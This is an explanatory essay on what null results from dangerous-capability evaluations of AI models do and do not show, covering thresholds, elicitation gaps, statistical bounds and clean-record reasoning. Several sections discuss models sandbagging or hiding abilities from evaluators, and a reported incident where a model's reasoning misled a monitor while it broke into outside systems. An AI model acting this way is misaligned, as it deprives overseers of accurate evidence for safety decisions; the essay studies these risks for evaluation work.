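# What an AI evaluation shows when it finds no dangerous capability

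## Capability, performance and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or working out how to make a biological weapon. Testers cannot let the model do the real thing, so they give it similar but safer tasks, score its attempts and compare the result with a level of ability that someone has designated as dangerous. The models tested are usually large language models, which read and write text and, with the right software around them, can also run programs, search the web and work through a long task alone.

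The companies that build the models do most of this testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house. For chemical and biological weapons, these included automated tests, red teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift trials (which measure how much better people do with the model than without it). Outside testers also tested the model, and their findings informed the launch decision. Governments also test models. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such work supports the British government's own understanding of AI risks.

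The result usually determines whether the developer has to add protections. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice at Google DeepMind. The company picks the level of capability at which misuse could occur and ties that level to a score on a set of tasks. If the model scores lower, the company argues that the model needs no protections against that misuse. So a *null result*, a test outcome in which the model did not show the capability tested for, can be the reason a developer leaves out a safeguard.

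More depends on the assessment under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers who sign it promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they don't, they must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add protections and assess it again. Developers sometimes act on a test even when no rule requires them to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that in April 2026 the company kept the model from general release largely because of its hacking skills, although its own policy did not require this.

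### Four things that reports run together

*Capability* means what a model can do when used in the right way, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. *Observed performance* is what a model did in a particular test or period of use. Evaluators see only observed performance. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that they have to infer capability from a variety of results.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a stricter definition adapted from philosophical work on human abilities. They hold that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They take "the model" to be the trained network alone and count everything around it (inserted prompts, content filters, tools) as background conditions. On this view, the same model can do badly in one software set-up and well in another with no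 change in its capability. Anyone who reports what a model can do without reporting how they drew it out has therefore described only a test configuration. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes this criticism of most of the academic literature on model capabilities.

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do. A model with a propensity to decline every question about pathogens may still know a great deal about them. Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in red teaming, uplift trials and some of the automated biology tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier *helpful-only model*, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Conversely, a model that completes a hacking task on request has shown that it can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that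 this is little evidence of when the model would attempt such a task or how reliably it would succeed.

*Risk* is the probability and severity of harm in the world, and it depends on the model, its safeguards and who is using it. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same capability because their weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) are identical, but their risks differ because their safeguards and users differ. Fable is open to the general public, with safeguards that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

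Evidence is also scarcest on how capability translates into risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes studies of how AI affects actual chemical and biological weapons development as rare, expensive and subject to legal and ethical limits. It leaves open whether current tests overstate or understate the danger.

### Two real thresholds

A *threshold* is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government requires extra protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model.

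A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The accompanying protections include filters that screen conversations, controls on who may bypass those filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the weights.

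CB-2 is about new weapons. The main obstacle to inventing one is that very few people know how, and a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace that rare expertise. The policy imagines a well-resourced team that could use the model to take a novel agent all the way from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes make this more definite:

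- The team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- The specialists might number in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

For a model at this level, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to a wider range of uses and to develop early detection and response measures that it can share with policymakers.

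Anthropic (2026) revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May. In April 2026, the threshold was still whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors get weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded at the time that, on a very literal reading, many models already did so, simply by making such people more productive. The revision changed less in practice than on paper, because the company had already been interpreting the old text as requiring help roughly equivalent to continuous access to a world-leading expert. But an outsider who took the old text literally would have been judging a different claim from the one Anthropic was testing.

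Neither threshold is a number, so somebody has to decide which test scores correspond to it. A cautious developer sets the score that triggers action below the level it thinks dangerous, and the gap between the two is the *safety margin*. The European code requires one, partly because evaluators may not have brought out the model's full capabilities and partly because the model may improve after the assessment. A developer can also be cautious by assuming that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has CB-1 capabilities, and treats its recent models as if they had. But it still has to defend its judgment that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

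### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

When a model completes a task, its capability is at least that high. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, regard this *lower bound* as conclusive. It is conclusive if the success was genuine (a faulty scoring program can produce a false one) and the claim is limited to the conditions of the test. One success in fifty runs shows that the model can do the task in that set-up, but not that it would do it reliably, which Harding and Sharadin's definition requires. Even one success is often enough to raise a safety concern, since an attacker who loses little by failing can accept the other forty-nine failures.

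A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because that attempt was poor. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives some mundane reasons for failure on a single item: a random error as the model generates its answer, an ambiguous question, or a program that parses the reply incorrectly. More runs and better questions will fix most of these problems.

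A harder problem is that the testers may have used the model badly in the same way every time. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, software around the model, extra computing or further training. The AI Security Institute's techniques include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

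The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance observed in a test and the best performance that better elicitation would produce. It can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of software flaw, in the original test on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime ran the same model with different supporting software, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

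An *upper bound* on a capability is a level that the capability does not exceed. To infer one from a test that the model failed, an evaluator has to argue that the elicitation gap is small. Barnett and Thiergart think present methods cannot establish this, but when developers conclude that a model is below a threshold, they assume that these methods sometimes can.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the asymmetry between successes and null results as a change in odds. Suppose a test is meant to show whether a model could produce some harmful output under any method at all, and the procedure reports a false success with probability ε. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/ε, or by 100 if the procedure errs one time in a hundred. A null result leaves the odds almost unchanged, however many trials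 were run, if the output is so rare that even a capable model would seldom produce it in the test.

### The zero-success bound

Failures are more informative about a narrower question: how often would this model succeed under this same procedure? Suppose each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. A large *p* makes an unbroken run of failures very unlikely, so the failures count against it. The convention is to reject any *p* that would have given such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

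$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The *zero-success bound* is the highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with no successes in *n* independent trials. Kaur traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 26% for ten trials. Ten failures in a row therefore cannot rule out a model that succeeds one time in four, since such a model would fail all ten trials about 6% of the time. The bound is roughly 3/*n*. This approximation is rough at ten trials, where it gives 30%, and good at a hundred, where it gives 3% and the exact figure is 2.95%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a success.

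That percentage, as Kaur stresses, belongs to the model together with the procedure, so changing the procedure changes the rate even when the model stays the same. If GPT-4 Turbo had scored zero in its first software set-up, a thousand more runs there would have tightened the bound on its success rate in that set-up but given no indication of how it would score with Naptime.

### An invented example

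In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could carry out serious attacks on computer networks. The evaluator obtains a helpful-only version and runs it thirty times on each of ten hacking tasks. Each run can use up to 2 million tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. The evaluator does not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the work). None of the 300 runs succeeds.

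Each of the ten tasks is a *proxy task*, a safe, measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. The 2 million tokens are the *inference budget*, the computing a model may use while working on a task. The evaluator's *access tier* is what it is allowed to use. Tiers range from the public product to the model's weights. This evaluator's tier is in between, because the model's refusals have been removed but it has had no further training.

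How much evidence the 300 failures provide depends on *test strength*, which is how likely a test is to reveal the capability if the model has it. Ten tasks that nearly any competent intruder would fail make a weak test, because a dangerous model would fail them too. Tasks can also be too easy. On a *saturated test*, models score near the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish levels of capability. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations, which left the company relying on noisy trends and its staff's impressions.

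The invented evaluator wants to conclude from its null result that a small group with $10,000 of computing would have under a 5% chance of succeeding even once. This group is the *reference actor*, the person or group, with stated skills, money, time and access, about whom a below-threshold claim is made. The evaluator specifies only that the group is small and what its computing budget is, but such descriptions can be more exact. For example, the European code describes one class of attacker that developers should secure their models against as having the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target.

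It also concerns people the evaluator never observed. They might spend their $10,000 on a few very long runs or on many short ones, with software the evaluator did not think of. "Even one success" covers every attempt they can afford, whereas the zero-success bound limits the success rate of a single trial.

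## Stating exactly what is claimed

The invented evaluator has 300 failed runs and wants to reach a conclusion about people who have never used the model. Several claims lie between those runs and that conclusion, and a sentence like "the model showed no dangerous capability" could mean any of them. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Nobody has observed the model causing harm in use.
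2. The model failed this test.
3. Under this test procedure, the model's success rate is below a stated figure.
4. A named reference actor could not reach the threshold with the model.
5. Nobody could reach the threshold with the model, whatever elicitation they used.

The order is rough because the claims do not all imply one another. For example, a model with a clean record in use can still succeed at the test. But claim 5 implies claim 4 for every possible actor, and evidence is generally harder to get for claims further down the list.

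### What each claim adds

To support Claim 1, someone only has to look for harm over a period of use. But if they find none, the reason may be harmless users or good filters rather than a lack of capability.

Claim 2 adds that somebody deliberately gave the model a dangerous task, or a proxy for one, and the model failed. The evidence is the log of the runs, plus some assurance that the scoring would have recognised a success. In the invented example the claim is true, but it covers only those 300 runs.

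Claim 3 is a prediction about what would happen if the evaluator ran the same test again, so it needs enough independent trials. If the 300 runs were independent attempts at equally hard tasks, zero successes would put the upper bound on the success rate at just under 1%. Kaur notes that such a rate depends on more than the model and the elicitation. It also depends on the scoring rule, the threat model (the attacker and attack that the evaluator has in mind) and how the evaluator samples the trials. For example, the rate will be higher if the judge counts borderline answers as harmful.

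Claim 4 is about other people, who may use methods the evaluator did not try against targets that were not in the test. A large sample is not enough to support it. Kaur sets two further conditions for a conclusion about use outside the test: the test inputs have to represent those the model will receive in that use, and the result has to hold beyond the particular items tested. The evaluator also needs a reason to think that its own elicitation was at least as good as these other people's would be. Developers cannot avoid this claim, because their thresholds are about people. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for instance, concerns what a team could achieve with the model's help, so placing a model below it involves a claim about that team.

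Claim 5 no longer specifies an actor, so failed trials provide very little evidence for it, no matter how many there are. To defend it, a developer would need another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of what the network can and cannot compute.

### The details a claim has to name

Claim 4 is useful only if a reader can tell who and what it covers. At a minimum, it should name the following:

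- The model version. Further training can change what a model does, so a result for one version does not automatically carry over to the next. The set-up needs the same precision: *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which the choice of elicitation mattered much more than the choice of model version on certain tasks.
- The safeguards, and whether they were on. If a filter blocked every dangerous answer, Harding and Sharadin would hold that the model kept its general ability and lacked only the ability to use it in that deployment. A claim that relies on the filter fails as soon as somebody gets round it.
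- The actor's skills and numbers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has in mind a non-expert working from ready-made red-teaming templates, which is a much weaker adversary than a state.
- The actor's resources, including money, computing, time and access to the weights.
- The reliability that would count as reaching the threshold.
- The period the claim covers, since prompts, tools and training methods improve after the test.

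Claims about what a model can do easily leave out reliability, and then opposite claims can be true of the same model. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves nine of the tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, so it is accurate to say either that it can do nine of the tasks or that it can't do any of them reliably. Which description matters more depends on whether the attacker can check the result and try again.

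*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claiming that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. Showing that a model is unreliable refutes only the last claim. A developer who then reports that the model "lacks" the capability is claiming more than the test supports.

The invented evaluator specified only a small group, $10,000 of computing and a 5% chance of even one success. A fuller claim might be that, for the next six months, three people with ordinary training in network security would have under a 5% chance of breaking into even one company network of the kind the tasks imitate. They would have $10,000 of computing, three months to work and the model with its refusals removed, but no access to its weights. This claim could still be false, but a critic could identify which part of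 it the 300 runs fail to support.

### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. Their main reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its limit, so more training, better software or a new way of interacting with the model might turn a failure into a success. They add that a model that can carry out some steps of an attack, or that narrowly fails at every step, might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt (in-context learning).

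Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only what people can get a model to do, which may be less than everything it could do. They accept that if evaluators are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses and still find none, this could, in principle, show that the model does not add to the risk of misuse. Evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune, but these last only while the weights stay secret.

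Barnett and Thiergart doubted that evaluations in 2024 met this standard. They thought evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, whose best capabilities are classified and therefore hard to estimate.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, turns the same idea into a method. Evaluators cannot test the people they are worried about, so they test a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous. If the stand-in cannot do the damage, the people it represents cannot either. In the post's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled. The red team only has to get more out of the model than the terrorists would, so evaluators need not show that it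 found the model's true limit.

This works only for a fixed deployment, in which the model and its surroundings do not change. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep improving the tools and training methods, and no red team can reproduce the work of the whole machine-learning research community. Redwood Research proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as methods improve. The red team can read the same published research as the terrorists, so it should stay ahead of them. But the developer can act on a worrying new result only if it still controls the model, which again requires secure weights.

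The argument also fails if the evaluator is weaker, in some way that matters, than the group it stands in for. The invented evaluator ran the model 300 times, which is a lot of attempts for a small group, but it stopped every run at 2 million tokens. It therefore never tested what a group could do by spending its whole $10,000 on one very long run.

### When the model itself behaves differently

The red team's work is an example of what Redwood Research calls *human-bounding elicitation*, which puts an upper bound on what people could achieve by prompting, fine-tuning or building software around a model. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* addresses the possibility that the model might do more in deployment than it did in the test, even if nobody tries to make it, because something in the real inputs unlocks dangerous behaviour. In particular, the model might have been *sandbagging*, or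 deliberately underperforming, during the test. For this second kind of elicitation, the stand-in is a version of the model the evaluator has prepared to show the worst that the original might do.

An evaluator can test for dangerous capabilities by prompting a helpful-only model. The argument for relying on this method begins with a list of the ways a model might underperform. An aversion to causing harm would probably appear across many training tasks, so training the model to comply should remove most of it. Sandbagging is harder to remove if the model does it only on a few strategically important tasks, because ordinary training may never include those tasks.

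The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research describes several ways this could also fail. Suppose a developer trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only when the task is to collude with another AI, and that task is in the test half, the training never corrects the sandbagging and the low score is misleading. Human demonstrations can also teach the wrong method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did, so training a model to work like a person could make it perform worse.

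### Mahran's theorem

These arguments concern how well the evaluator elicits the model's capabilities. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) examines what the evaluator can perceive, and proves that behaviour alone cannot show that a model lacks a *distinction*, meaning the ability to tell two particular inputs apart. A model needs many distinctions to do a task well, because if it treats two inputs alike when no single answer suits both, it will get at least one of them wrong.

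Suppose that the model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can tell apart, and perhaps others as well. Then some way of replying exists that exactly reproduces the behaviour of an agent that perceives no more than the evaluator does. The proof is short. Write $P_A(s)$ for what the evaluator perceives when it receives input $s$, and $P_B(s)$ for what the model perceives. Because the model draws all the evaluator's distinctions, there is a function $h$ that turns the model's perception into the evaluator's by throwing away detail:

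$$P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)).$$

An agent that perceives only $P_A(s)$ must choose its replies by some rule $E$. The model can give exactly the same replies by computing $E(h(P_B(s)))$, and so hide the extra distinctions it draws. But it cannot fake a distinction it doesn't draw, because it gives the same reply to any two inputs it cannot tell apart, and if no reply is right for both, it fails on at least one.

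Mahran's example has twenty possible inputs. Each is a worked solution whose reasoning is either valid or flawed and whose final answer is a digit from 0 to 9. The evaluator sends the model a solution and, because it reads only the final answer, accepts any solution with the same final answer in reply.

One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, while another reads only the answer. If both give the same valid solution, ending in the right digit, for each of the twenty inputs, both pass and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. A model that misreads 8 as 3 fails because it must answer both digits in the same way.

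Adding a second evaluator that reads the reasoning lets the model that also reads it show this ability, by returning flawed solutions when it receives them. If the model hides the ability and keeps replying with valid solutions, it fails on the ten flawed ones, just as the less perceptive model does. Better evaluators let a cooperative model demonstrate more ability, but they still cannot distinguish concealment from weakness.

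The theorem makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that the model's reply depends only on what it detects in the input, which includes any random seed, and that nothing carries over from one test item to the next. It also assumes that the model distinguishes two inputs either fully or not at all, whereas real models may distinguish them partially. The theorem shows only that a suitable way of replying exists. A real model might be unable to compute it, or might lack the information needed to predict how the weaker model it is imitating would behave.

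Being able to tell inputs apart is also very different from having a skill. A program that can only copy its input still distinguishes every input from every other. Language models can copy text too, so a missing distinction will seldom be the reason one fails at a hacking task. The possibility of concealment does carry over to capabilities. If a model exactly imitates one that lacks an ability, an evaluator who only watches its behaviour cannot discover that it has the ability. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperated. This result does not cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model.

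### How far the three positions conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the positions address different claims. When Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations give upper bounds, they reject claim 5. Their exception for misuse concerns claim 4, as does Redwood Research's stand-in argument. A participant in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* makes a similar distinction for forecasts. The participant thinks a strict guarantee against all future elicitation is unachievable, but that it is realistic to estimate a range of capability and act if the top of the range crosses an agreed level.

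Mahran's theorem also bears on claim 4, though less directly. A model that imitated a weaker one perfectly for everyone would be useless to an attacker who could only prompt it. The dangerous case is a model that seems weak to the evaluator but works properly for the attacker. Using a red team as a stand-in for the attacker therefore also assumes that the model responds to both in the same way. Establishing that takes generalization-bounding elicitation or other evidence that the model is not sandbagging, however skilled the red team is.

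The positions do conflict over AI systems that act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear, even in principle, how evaluators could reliably find the capabilities that such a system might use against them. Fine-tuning needs examples, and nobody can supply examples of a kind of software vulnerability that no human has discovered. Redwood Research acknowledges similar limits but treats how well elicitation works as an empirical question and describes evidence a developer could offer. Some of that evidence weakens as models become more capable, such as Redwood's argument that the models of the time could barely work out that sandbagging was an option.

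The stand-in argument is sound for misuse by people with modest resources, though each case needs a check that the stand-in really was stronger. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that high-confidence assurances about the worst case are beyond established evaluation methods. It also notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported in 2025 that they could not rule out certain harmful capabilities in their models. This is a legitimate result to publish. A developer that reports it declines to make claim 4 without asserting that the model is dangerous.

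### Why claim 5 is hard to define

Another problem with claim 5 is that "whatever elicitation they used" has no clear meaning, as Harding and Sharadin's full definition helps to show. They say a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions (prompts, tools, sampling settings and so on) in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that thing. An evaluator can therefore show that a model has the capability by finding one such set, but showing that it lacks the capability requires ruling out every set, and Harding and Sharadin's own test procedure tries only several.

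It is also unclear which conditions should count. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it did not add the numbers. Harding and Sharadin would check for this by changing the numbers, which should change the answer, and by rewording the question, which should not. A hacking test would raise the same doubt if the prompt contained a working attack program, because almost any model could pass the test by copying it.

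The definition must also include reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including the plans for a weapon. If one success under any conditions were enough, claim 5 would be false even of this program.

Harding and Sharadin also discuss safety training so effective that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt something harmful. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Under their basic definition, the model would then have a capability that no prompt could bring out. They consider this a problem and suggest amending the definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a rival definition with a similar consequence. Under that definition, a model has a capability if it contains a circuit able to perform the computation,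 even if the circuit is never active.

Fine-tuning causes the most practical difficulty. If claim 5 covers unlimited training, it is false of nearly every model, because an attacker could train a weak model into a strong one. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. Evaluators then have to distinguish training that brings out an existing capability from training that teaches a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can look identical before training, because a model may get the same score whether the capability is hidden or absent. The difference matters for security because someone with few resources may be able to draw out a hidden capability with little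 data, while teaching a new one takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

Their proposed measure is the amount of useful information that training puts into the model. A model's *loss* on an example can be expressed as the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given the model's predictions, so an answer the model expected costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. For $n$ training examples, the excess description length is

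$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is large if the model started out badly and took many examples to improve. If a model becomes good at a broad task after absorbing only a few bits, it probably had most of the capability already.

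Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and simplified models. It yields a quantity but doesn't set the point where elicitation ends and teaching begins, so someone still has to choose that limit, whether in bits or in data and computing. The resulting claim covers only people who stay within the limit, which makes it a version of claim 4.

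## What a record without observed harm shows

A developer can make claim 1, that nobody has observed the model causing harm in use, without running any tests. Such records do influence reviewers' conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer's intentions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such actions was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

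A model can be capable of causing harm even if no harm has been observed. Perhaps few people tried to do harm with it, or safeguards stopped those who did. Some attempts may have failed by chance. Harm may also have occurred without anyone noticing it or tracing it to the model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which the last possibility was open. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations the filters would have flagged.

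Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about the contractors, but it is little evidence about the models, because hardly anyone seems to have tried to misuse them.

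### A model of the clean record

Suppose an evaluator expects *A* serious attempts to cause harm over some period. If the model is capable, each attempt succeeds with chance *s*, and somebody notices each success and traces it to the model with chance *d*. The expected number of noticed harms is then *Asd*. If attempts arrive at random and independently of one another, the number of noticed harms follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

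$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{capable}) = e^{-Asd}.$$

In this simple version, a model without the capability always has a clean record. If the evaluator starts with a probability *p* that the model is capable, Bayes' rule gives the probability after seeing the clean record:

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,e^{-Asd}}{p\,e^{-Asd} + (1-p)}.$$

In the invented example, suppose that the model has also been on limited release for three months and that nobody has reported an attack on a network. Before looking at this record, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model could carry out serious attacks. The evaluator sets *s* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.5. With twenty attempts, *Asd* is 1 and a capable model would have a clean record 37% of the time, so the evaluator's estimate falls from 20% to about 8%. With two attempts, a capable model would have a clean record 90% of the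 time, so the estimate falls only to about 18%.

| Invented case | *A* | *s* | *d* | Chance of a clean record if capable | Probability of capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty attempts | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 37% | 8% |
| Two attempts | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 18% |
| Two attempts, every success noticed | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 82% | 17% |
| Twenty attempts, filter stops 95% | 20 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 95% | 19% |
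| A hundred attempts | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Only the product of the three inputs matters, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. The number of attempts usually matters most, because it can plausibly vary by a factor of thousands. The chance of noticing a success can't exceed 1, so an evaluator who already notices half of all successes can at most double that chance.

The better a safeguard such as a filter works, the less a record without observed harm shows about the underlying model. A developer who cites months of harmless use as a reason to remove the filter is relying on a record that may be harmless only because the filter was there.

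### When absence of evidence counts

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is false if taken literally. His main example is a search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one would support the hypothesis that the two species have a common ancestor. If finding a fossil is more likely when the hypothesis is true, then finding none must be less likely when it is true, because the chances of finding one and finding none add up to 1. So an unsuccessful search always counts against the hypothesis to some degree. Sober reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

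On this approach, the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. For a clean record, the ratio of these probabilities is $e^{-Asd}$ to 1. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.37 with twenty attempts and 0.90 with two.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replies that people often cannot agree on this ratio. Finding a fossil of the intermediate form proves that the form existed, however unlikely anyone thought the find. If the search fails, the conclusion depends on how the animals lived, how often their remains would fossilise and whether the expedition dug in the right places. People who disagree about these things will also disagree about whether the animals never existed or the expedition hasn't looked hard enough. Strevens excludes expeditions that never finished digging, because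 the truck broke down, say, since finding nothing on one of those is not evidence of absence. Anthropic's contractor platforms were much like an unfinished dig until the company went back to the transcripts.

Strevens's objection applies fully to AI misuse, where there is no agreed figure for any of the three inputs. But a developer can publish its own estimates, and a reader who thinks its estimate of the number of attempts is too high can substitute a lower one.

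### Estimating the three inputs

The amount of use is a poor guide to the number of attempts, as the 133 million contractor exchanges show. Attempts that the developer has caught are a better starting point. Anthropic (2026) published a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, a broadcaster, the cases included people trying to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Caught attempts are a minimum, but dividing their number by the share that monitoring is thought to catch gives a rough total.

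The attempts also have to come from the kind of people a threshold concerns. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns well-funded teams trying to invent a new weapon. There may be very few such teams, and the expected number of attempts in a model's first three months could be well below one. Three months without observed harm would then be almost no evidence about whether the model had reached CB-2, even if millions of people had used it.

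The chance of success if the model is capable is harder to estimate. This model's failures can't be used to estimate it, since they may be due to a lack of capability. An evaluator could start with the success rate of human experts with the relevant skill, or of an older model known to have the ability, and then reduce it to account for safeguards and for steps the model can't help with, such as obtaining materials.

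A developer can estimate its chance of noticing harm by running its monitors on cases it already knows to be harmful. Anthropic did this with three incidents from 2026 in which its models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact caught two of the three. They missed the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems under attack were simulated. Three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but this miss suggests that monitors may be least reliable for models that justify their actions most convincingly.

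### How little failure-free operation proves

Even perfect monitoring can't make up for a short record. Software engineers faced this limit long before language models existed, in systems whose failure could kill people. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for airliners: fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

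Suppose that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini describe what an observer believed about the rate beforehand with two numbers, *a* and *b*. The chance that the program runs for a further *t* hours without failing is

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

For an observer with no prior knowledge (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0), this becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After a thousand hours without failure, the observer can expect another thousand with probability one half, and another nine thousand with probability one in ten. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, this observer would first need to see a billion such hours, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

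Someone with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In one example, an observer wants a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the program meets that standard before the test starts.

By the same reasoning, two months of public use without a disaster would, on their own, give even odds of two more months without one. METR's weeks without a major incident are useful evidence about problems that would occur every few days, but very weak evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in thirty years. METR rightly used them only to supplement other evidence.

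The calculation also requires that future use resemble past use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An AI model's circumstances change often, for example when its developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter, and a record from before the change may not apply afterwards.

Developers may also cite the safety record of their earlier models. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started with no idea how good it was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five harmless releases, there would still be a one in seven chance that the sixth goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini think such figures are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. New AI models usually differ on purpose, since they are built to do things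 that the previous ones couldn't.

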